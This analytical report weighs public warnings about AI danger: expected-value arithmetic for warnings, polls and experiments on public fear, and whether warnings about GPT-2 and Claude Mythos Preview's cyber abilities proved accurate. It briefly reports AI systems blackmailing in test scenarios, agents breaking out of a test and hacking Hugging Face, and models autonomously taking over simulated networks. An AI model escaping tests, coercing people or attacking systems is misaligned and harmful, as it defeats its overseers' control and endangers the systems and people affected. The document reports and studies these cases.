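A simple formula brings the benefit and the cost together. The expected net value of a warning is:

p × r × L − C

Here p is the chance of the danger, L is the loss if it happens, and r is the share of that loss the warning would prevent. C is the harm done by the fear the warning causes, including anxiety, lost investment and careers people avoid.

Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000, and a warning would prevent 10% of that loss. These numbers are illustrative, and any unit works as long as the loss and the harm from fear are measured in the same one. If the danger comes, the warning prevents a loss of 100. That happens one time in 20, so the warning prevents a loss of 5 on average and is worth giving if the fear it causes does less than 5 in harm.

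If C is 3, the warning is worth giving even though it will be a false alarm 19 times out of 20. Each false alarm wastes 3, whereas failing to warn of a danger that does come gives up a saving of 100. A list of predicted catastrophes that never happened therefore doesn't by itself show that the warnings were unjustified. Critics also need to know what probability the speaker gave, which is a good reason to insist on the second test.

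Huang puts the probability that AI will end the world at zero, and he thinks warnings do more harm than people suppose. Amodei thinks several dangers are likely enough to worry about, and that candour helps reduce them because people cannot deal with a danger they don't take seriously. The two sides argue much less about how far warnings reduce danger, although that matters just as much. Public alarm averts harm only if it leads somebody with influence over AI, such as a developer, a legislator or a large customer, to act differently.

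The value of r can even be negative, as when some of OpenAI's early backers acted on their fear of Google and added another competitor to the race.

The four tests fit into this calculation. Evidence and a stated probability help people estimate p. A mechanism and efficacy information should raise r, because they show where and how to intervene. Tone probably affects mainly C. If the finding about moderate and high fear carries over to AI, making a warning more frightening than necessary raises C but not r. This is the best argument for Huang's advice to tone things down, but it does not support silence, because silence makes r zero.

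### How false alarms lower the value of later warnings

People may stop listening after too many false alarms. This warning fatigue lowers r in the formula. Suppose that each false alarm reduces r by a tenth of its current value and that C stays at 3. The first warning saves 5 on average, but after five false alarms the next would save only 2.95. That is less than C, so the warning would no longer be worth giving, although the danger is as likely as ever. The speaker may still have been right to give each earlier warning. Anyone deciding whether to issue a warning should therefore include the damage to future warnings among its harms.

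False alarms don't have to damage a speaker's credibility. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives to miss as few heart attacks as possible. Patients with chest pain keep coming, presumably because a check is little trouble and they understand why doctors err on that side. A speaker who states a 5% chance likewise asks listeners to accept that the warning will probably be a false alarm, so they have less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens. Saying "AI could do this within a year" is riskier for the speaker's credibility than it looks, because listeners may remember it as a failed prediction even though the speaker can always claim to have been right.

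One company's false alarm can also lower r for the others, since few people track the accuracy of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety separately. A speaker who exaggerates a warning gets all the attention from it but shares the loss of trust with the others. Speakers therefore have an incentive to exaggerate, even if they would all be better off showing restraint.

### Price's argument from a vast loss

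Price thinks public debate about AI has neglected a basic rule of safety, which he sums up as "big bang, low bar". The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss the harms AI was already causing. Price asks why people should not discuss both existential risk and present harms.

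Price supports the rule with an argument about the burden of proof. Courts would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one, so the prosecution has to prove its case. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a danger to eight billion people would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it, so the heavier burden falls on those who want to dismiss it. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

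The formula shows why his argument is so powerful. If L rises from 1,000 to a billion while r stays at 10% and C at 3, the warning is worth giving even if the chance of the danger is only about three in 100 million. But the same arithmetic seems to justify any alarm, however far-fetched. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the wallet.

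Price calls the objection reasonable and gives two replies. The first is to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, which rules out the mugger. The second is that the problem does not arise for AI, because people in the field give probabilities that are "very far from tiny". Both replies help, but they make the argument depend more on the experts' estimates and less on the size of the loss. Hinton has admitted that estimates like his are close to guesswork. Price answers that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, and it makes a confident estimate of zero hard to defend, but it does not make the experts' guesses more reliable.

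Slowing down AI development could also lead to a vast loss. Amodei fears that authoritarian states could use AI to establish a global dictatorship if democracies fall behind, and Huang fears that his country will lose its lead through timidity. If slowing down and speeding up both carry a small chance of disaster, both meet the low bar for being taken seriously, but the rule doesn't help us choose between them.

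Price's argument best supports his actual claim, that the danger deserves serious attention. Research, testing and advice to governments cost little compared with the possible loss, and they frighten few people. A chief executive who tells a television audience that AI might kill them causes more fear, and needs some reason to think the audience can help. A person can consistently accept Price's "big bang, low bar" argument and still find a particular interview irresponsible.

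### Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei opens *The Adolescence of Technology* by saying that people who discuss AI's dangers should avoid "doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene as surgically as possible. By doomerism he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. He thinks the least sensible people speaking about AI risk in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable by demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. By 2026, he says, politicians were paying more attention to AI's opportunities just as the real danger was getting closer. In terms of the formula, he is accusing those earlier speakers of lowering r for everyone who came after them.

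The essay covers five dangers: AI systems that turn against people, individuals who use AI for mass destruction, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change.

Outsiders can check much of Amodei's evidence. He cites experiments that Anthropic has publicised, such as the blackmail scenarios, and outside work, such as the evaluation group METR's estimate that one Claude model could do tasks that take humans about four hours with 50% reliability. His evidence on biological weapons, the form of misuse that worries him most, is harder to check. He writes that AI models may be "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, but this rests on Anthropic's own measurements, and he has good reason not to explain how to make such a weapon. His claims about the speed of progress rest partly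 on his experience inside the company, where he can "feel the pace".

In the essay, Amodei says that "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for weeks, could be as little as one to two years away. He gives a range of one to five years for his forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs, and complains that some critics missed the range and thought he was describing the present.

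His probabilities are much vaguer. He writes of a "decent chance", a "serious risk" and a "measurable probability" without giving figures. Near the beginning he says that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". That modesty is admirable, but he could have expressed his uncertainty as a numerical probability. Without one, readers cannot tell whether he thinks a major biological attack has a 2% or a 40% chance. One of his more testable statements is his hope that it would be feasible during 2026 to train Claude so that it almost never went against the spirit of its constitution, Anthropic's document of values for the model. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July suggest that this was optimistic.

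The mechanism is clearest for biological weapons. Amodei argues that the few people who now have the skill to release a plague tend to have careers, discipline and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. An AI that guides an amateur through each step would remove that protection. He also raises the objection he considers strongest, that disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work or may not want to infect themselves.

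He is less specific about how AI systems might turn against people. He rejects the theory that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, calling it a "vague conceptual argument", and suggests several other possibilities, such as a model imitating the rebellious machines of science fiction. But he says "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens". He may be right, since engineers can expect a complicated system to fail without knowing which part will fail first. But the lack of a specific story makes his warning harder to test and act on.

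The essay does well on efficacy information. Amodei follows four of the five dangers with a section on defences; the exception is indirect effects. His proposals include filters that block answers about bioweapons (close to 5% of the cost of running some models), laws requiring companies to disclose risks, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, limits on chip sales to China, and progressive taxation. Most of these are for companies and governments to carry out. He gives ordinary readers little specific guidance beyond saying that citizens "need to band together".

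He also admits that his economic remedies are ways to buy time, and says that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable", though he sees room for a slight moderation. Eight months later he was calling for a slowdown. New incidents may well have justified the change, but the public had by then heard him both rule out a substantial slowdown and call a slowdown necessary.

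Amodei follows his own advice on doomerism in substance but ignores it in style. He denies that catastrophe is inevitable, says the odds are good if people act carefully, and asks for limited rules until there is stronger evidence. He also criticises others for language reminiscent of science fiction, yet his own essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*. His chapter on rogue AI takes its title, "I'm sorry, Dave", from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the essay ends with "We have no time to lose." Readers can reasonably object to the tone, but the lack of probabilities is a more serious problem, and a calmer draft could have had it too.

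### Huang's "0% chance"

Reassurance is also a claim about the future, so the same tests apply. Huang's claim that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 does better than Amodei's essay on the second test because it gives a specific probability and date. But nobody would be left to hold him to it if he were wrong, so a forecast about serious but survivable AI accidents by 2030 would put more of his credibility at stake.

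He does less well on evidence, because the lack of science he criticizes in the warnings also leaves his own figure unsupported. Price would ask whether someone so dismissive had realistically estimated the chance that he is wrong.

Huang's reassurance relies on engineering, backed by existing law, to prevent the harm. This is efficacy information, but it supports the claim that people can manage the danger better than the claim that there is none. Weeks earlier, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026), he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, because a lab can lose control of a system without ending the world. But the August remark was more useful, because in it he told labs what to do and when.

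## Whether warnings make the public more afraid

Huang complains that most of what people hear about AI's dangers frightens them more than it informs them. This criticism is fair only if the public is worried about AI and the warnings are a large part of the reason. Polls support the first claim, at least for the United States. The second is much harder to establish, because warnings became common at about the same time as chatbots, and people have many other reasons to worry.

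### How American concern has moved

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

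| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern among all adults jumped once, by 14 points, and has hardly moved since. The jump came between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, according to the field dates in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew had changed the question's wording after 2021, but it used the same wording in the surveys before and after the jump.

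The timing fits Huang's explanation well. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, Altman's Senate testimony and the Statement on AI Risk all fell within those months. But the December survey took place only a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, so many people also had their first experience of a capable chatbot during the same period. The poll cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of that experience.

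The next three years fit Huang's claim less well. Thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, yet the share of worried adults was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023. The first warnings may have already reached everyone who was open to persuasion, or the later ones may have kept concern from falling as people got used to AI. But a claim that is consistent with both rising and steady concern is hard to test.

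Although the total was flat, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. If national warnings were the main influence, concern would probably move in the same direction across age groups, unless the groups heard different warnings or reacted to them differently. That may have happened with warnings about jobs, since the best-known forecasts are about entry-level work. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

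Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) attributes their pessimism to alarming headlines and predictions, which it says are "clearly influencing" the mood. That may well be true, but Pew asked people what they felt and expected, not what had shaped their views. Graduates could also have become pessimistic through their own experience of looking for work.

### The polls of September 2026

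Pew's latest survey came before the labs' disclosures in July 2026 and Amodei's warning on 12 September. Several other pollsters began surveys soon afterwards.

The poll most likely to show a jump in fear ran from 18 to 21 September, starting six days after Amodei's warning. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a trend in its title and reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. At the end of September, 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

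In another survey, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

These figures are high, but most are single readings, which cannot show a change. Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to Amodei, because the public had also just learned that AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and that safety researchers had resigned from Anthropic. To isolate the effect of his interview, a pollster would need to have asked the same question just before and just after it, with little else in the news.

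People also hear from those who deny the danger, which may partly explain the gap between the parties. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax that month, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. If so, his influence was limited, because Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

Question wording also affects the results a good deal. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did in Pew's survey. Only 9% chose the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which both offered a middle one. Every survey still found more negative views than positive ones, so the direction of American opinion is about as certain as polling can make it. But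 because wording affects the size of the results, the difference between Pew's 52% and Quinnipiac's 73% does not show that negative opinion is rising. Huang's guess that 80% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good looks too high beside Pew's figures, although Pew asked about feelings rather than consequences.

### What people fear most

Human extinction is a common worry about AI, but not the main one. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others" than about AI itself threatening humanity.

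Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 to rate their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI on a seven-point scale. Realistic fake photos and audio meant to sway an election ranked first, with almost 40% extremely concerned. AI-generated calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal information ranked second, with just over half very or extremely concerned. Fewer than 30% were that worried about robots caring for the elderly. The two leading fears were both about people misusing AI, though the list did not include extinction.

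Jobs are the other major worry. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. He can picture "a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate around the clock, and he can see what that would mean for him without a warning from an AI executive.

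Loss of control has nonetheless become an ordinary political concern. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as said the same about protecting workers. This concern is closer to what Amodei talks about than worry about scams is, and it is the part of public opinion his warnings are most likely to have influenced.

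### Other countries

The most prominent warnings come from American executives talking to American journalists, so one might expect Americans to be unusually worried about AI, and they are. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited in the Pew Research Center's 2025 surveys, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The median across the 25 countries Pew surveyed that spring was 34%. But Italians were as worried as Americans, even though they had probably heard less from Amodei and Altman.

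More recent surveys suggest that people in wealthier countries worry more about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries and reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income ones. Gallup also polled 37 countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in the West. Yet in 34 of Gallup's countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The two surveys are consistent, because someone can like AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

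*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from 29 countries, collected in 2024, about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery, and found that differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest was between people in the same country, many of whom must have seen much the same news. This is only weak evidence against warnings as the main cause, because neighbours can follow very different media and none of the three questions was about catastrophe.

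### Three experiments with headlines

Unlike a poll, an experiment can test whether warnings cause fear, because the researchers decide at random who sees one. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 American participants in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

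Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

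Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment measured AI's "capability" by having them rate how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which mixes likelihood with capability. In the second experiment, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

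The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance alone.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
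|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
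| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

People who have just read five warnings about AI think it is more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect is modest, as it was for the frightening health messages that psychologists have tested. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's length from end to end. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3% of the scale's length and could easily be chance.

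The reported results also measure how dangerous people think AI is, rather than the fear Huang is concerned about. Someone can decide that AI is more dangerous without becoming more afraid of it. The second experiment included questions about feelings towards AI, but the main article does not report the answers.

### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test a different complaint about warnings, that talk of existential risk draws concern away from harms AI causes now (the distraction hypothesis). The 2023 Nature editorial that Price criticises made this argument, and Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion. If this is true of the public, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

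On the whole, the existential headlines did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms too, by 0.18 points. This gives Huang's position some support, because it suggests that a warning about one danger can make AI look worse in general. The effect was weaker in the third experiment and not statistically significant.

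The result that best fits the hypothesis comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, but a difference of 0.001 is a poor reason to dismiss the finding. A better reason for doubt is that the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found a small rise. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a slight distraction remains possible. The drop may also be an effect of comparison, since readers can think a biased hiring program has less impact than human extinction without caring any less about the program.

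In all groups, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. Hoes's conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more cautious than the paper's title. She said only that people can discuss distant dangers without automatically becoming less alert to current ones.

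Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that their main concern was always the limited capacity of institutions, which surveys of readers don't measure. Newspapers have limited front-page space, foundations have fixed budgets, and regulators can write only so many rules in a year. Extinction could crowd out discrimination as a priority for all three even if every member of the public kept worrying about both.

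*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this institutional version as the claim that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. The paper finds little support for any of these effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks but signed others about deepfakes. Google searches suggest that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew.

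One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so a critic might want independent confirmation. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because it shows that people kept paying attention to present harms, but not how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-off, because some work on present harms, such as removing biased material from training data, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

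### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a much stronger warning than five headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

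People answered an anonymous poll before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies kept developing AI largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89.

The mean estimate, which is a better guide here than the median, rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most listeners (61%) did not change their answers. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down. The median rose from 50% to 70% because people had to choose one of seven ranges, and it jumped from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%).

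Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate, nobody lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, which is too few to mean much. If the pattern holds elsewhere, warnings have the largest effect on the people least able to judge them. But the same pattern would appear if the newcomers were simply learning something, since the experts had presumably heard the arguments before.

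There are good reasons not to generalise from this audience. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was 50% before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, and their median estimate was 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed with the sentence in the Statement on AI Risk, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these problems, as well as the possibility that people felt some pressure to agree with him. There was no control group, and the second poll came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the estimates had fallen back a month later.

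Still, in both the talk and the headline studies, direct exposure to a warning raised people's estimates of the danger, slightly on average and more among those new to it. Neither study shows that most Americans became worried this way.

### Other causes of concern

**Personal use** of AI seems to go with slightly less concern within the United States. In Palm and colleagues' survey, experience with a tool such as ChatGPT was associated with a concern score about a quarter of a point lower on a seven-point scale. Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid using it. The pattern reverses between countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Young Americans are an exception within the United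 States. Most of them use chatbots, yet they are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026).

Layoffs, actual or expected, are an obvious alternative explanation for public fear. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Some of them have probably read Amodei's forecast about office jobs, and others have probably seen a colleague leave and not be replaced.

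**Distrust of technology companies** matters too. Palm and colleagues found less concern about AI among people who thought Silicon Valley should be free to innovate, and among people with more faith in science. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government lets these companies "do whatever they want". She is angry about who is in charge, and a more soothing tone from the companies' executives might well make her angrier. Data centres have also become an issue in local and national elections, for reasons that have little to do with what AI might do one day.

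Fiction probably prepares people to believe in rogue machines, but there is little evidence for this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of seeing AI systems as nearly human, but it does not measure whether anyone is afraid as a result.

**Reported incidents** are the hardest cause to separate from warnings, because the same companies report the incidents and issue the warnings. The July disclosures came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amodei's agent-swarm warning followed about two months later. Anyone who became more worried that summer might have been reacting to the incidents, the disclosures or the interviews. If the incidents frighten people, Huang's advice to speak more calmly would reduce fear only if executives also said less about what had happened, and he has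 not asked them to hide anything.

Palm and colleagues can show only that these attitudes are correlated. Distrust could cause worry about AI or result from it, or a gloomy temperament could cause both.

### Years of exposure

Americans have heard warnings about AI for more than three years. A single experiment with headlines cannot show how those warnings have affected them, because that depends heavily on how quickly the effect of each warning fades.

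Suppose someone reads a batch of such headlines every week, each batch adds 0.25 points to their rating of the danger, and a share s of the accumulated effect survives until the following week. The effect eventually settles at:

0.25 / (1 − s)

If half of the effect remains each week, the total settles at 0.5 points, which is still modest. If nine-tenths remains, it settles at 2.5 points, more than half the length of a five-point scale. Both rates are invented, and Hoes and Gilardi questioned each person only once, so their results are compatible with either. The formula also assumes that the fiftieth batch has as much effect as the first, but people might grow bored, or become more convinced as more speakers agree.

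Ordinary exposure differs from the experiments in other ways. People choose much of what they read, and those who click on stories about extinction may already be worried. They hear warnings from named executives whom they trust or dislike, discuss those warnings with friends, and hear politicians dismiss them. A warning can also lead journalists to write more stories about AI going wrong, which people who read the warning then see.

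Another problem is that the control group saw no headlines during the experiment, but by February 2024 its members had already lived through the pause letter, the Statement on AI Risk and a year of news about both. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen dozens. If the warnings of 2023 had most of their effect the first time people heard them, an experiment in 2024 would largely miss it. That would fit Pew's series, in which concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, but so would a public reaction to ChatGPT.

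## Whether past warnings about capabilities proved accurate

Fear of AI is excessive only if it exceeds the danger, so polls cannot show whether people are too worried. Checking whether earlier warnings came true is a better test. The best-known warnings combine a claim about a capability with a forecast of harm. These need to be judged separately, because a developer can be right about the capability and wrong about the harm.

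### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper describing the model.

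OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right, but much of the press reported only that the model was too dangerous to release. Several researchers accused the company of hype and objected that they could not check claims about a model they did not have. One of them was Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, who complained that OpenAI was spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce.

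OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, a Cornell team found that people often thought the model's news stories were credible, and a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt it to produce propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's warning was therefore mostly right about GPT-2's capabilities but wrong about the harm the model would do. The harm forecast looks better for language models in general. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people used language models for scams, junk news sites and propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience from them. OpenAI correctly predicted the kinds of misuse, but it was years early and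 probably overestimated how much damage fake text would do.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic was less specific about future harm, saying that other developers would have similar abilities before long and that the consequences "could be severe".

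Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could repair software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Huang's company, Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free use.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. Huang later attributed such warnings to salesmanship.

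Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review explains that some comparisons with GPT-5.5 used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch combined about 15 tests into one index, which mostly measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

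Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. This rise is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it looks, because Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software used in countless other programs, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

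### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. It builds simulated company networks and measures how often a model can take one over without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a network called The Last Ones, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

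The institute cautioned that the network was small and weakly defended, that nobody was watching for intruders, and that the model began with access to it. Mythos Preview also failed to complete an attack on a second network, Cooling Tower.

Those limits did not last long. The table shows how many attempts ended in success in each round of tests.

| Reported | Model | Network | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
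| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

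The May results come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also shows that the institute had underestimated the pace. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. Anthropic had correctly predicted that others would soon catch up, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

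Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

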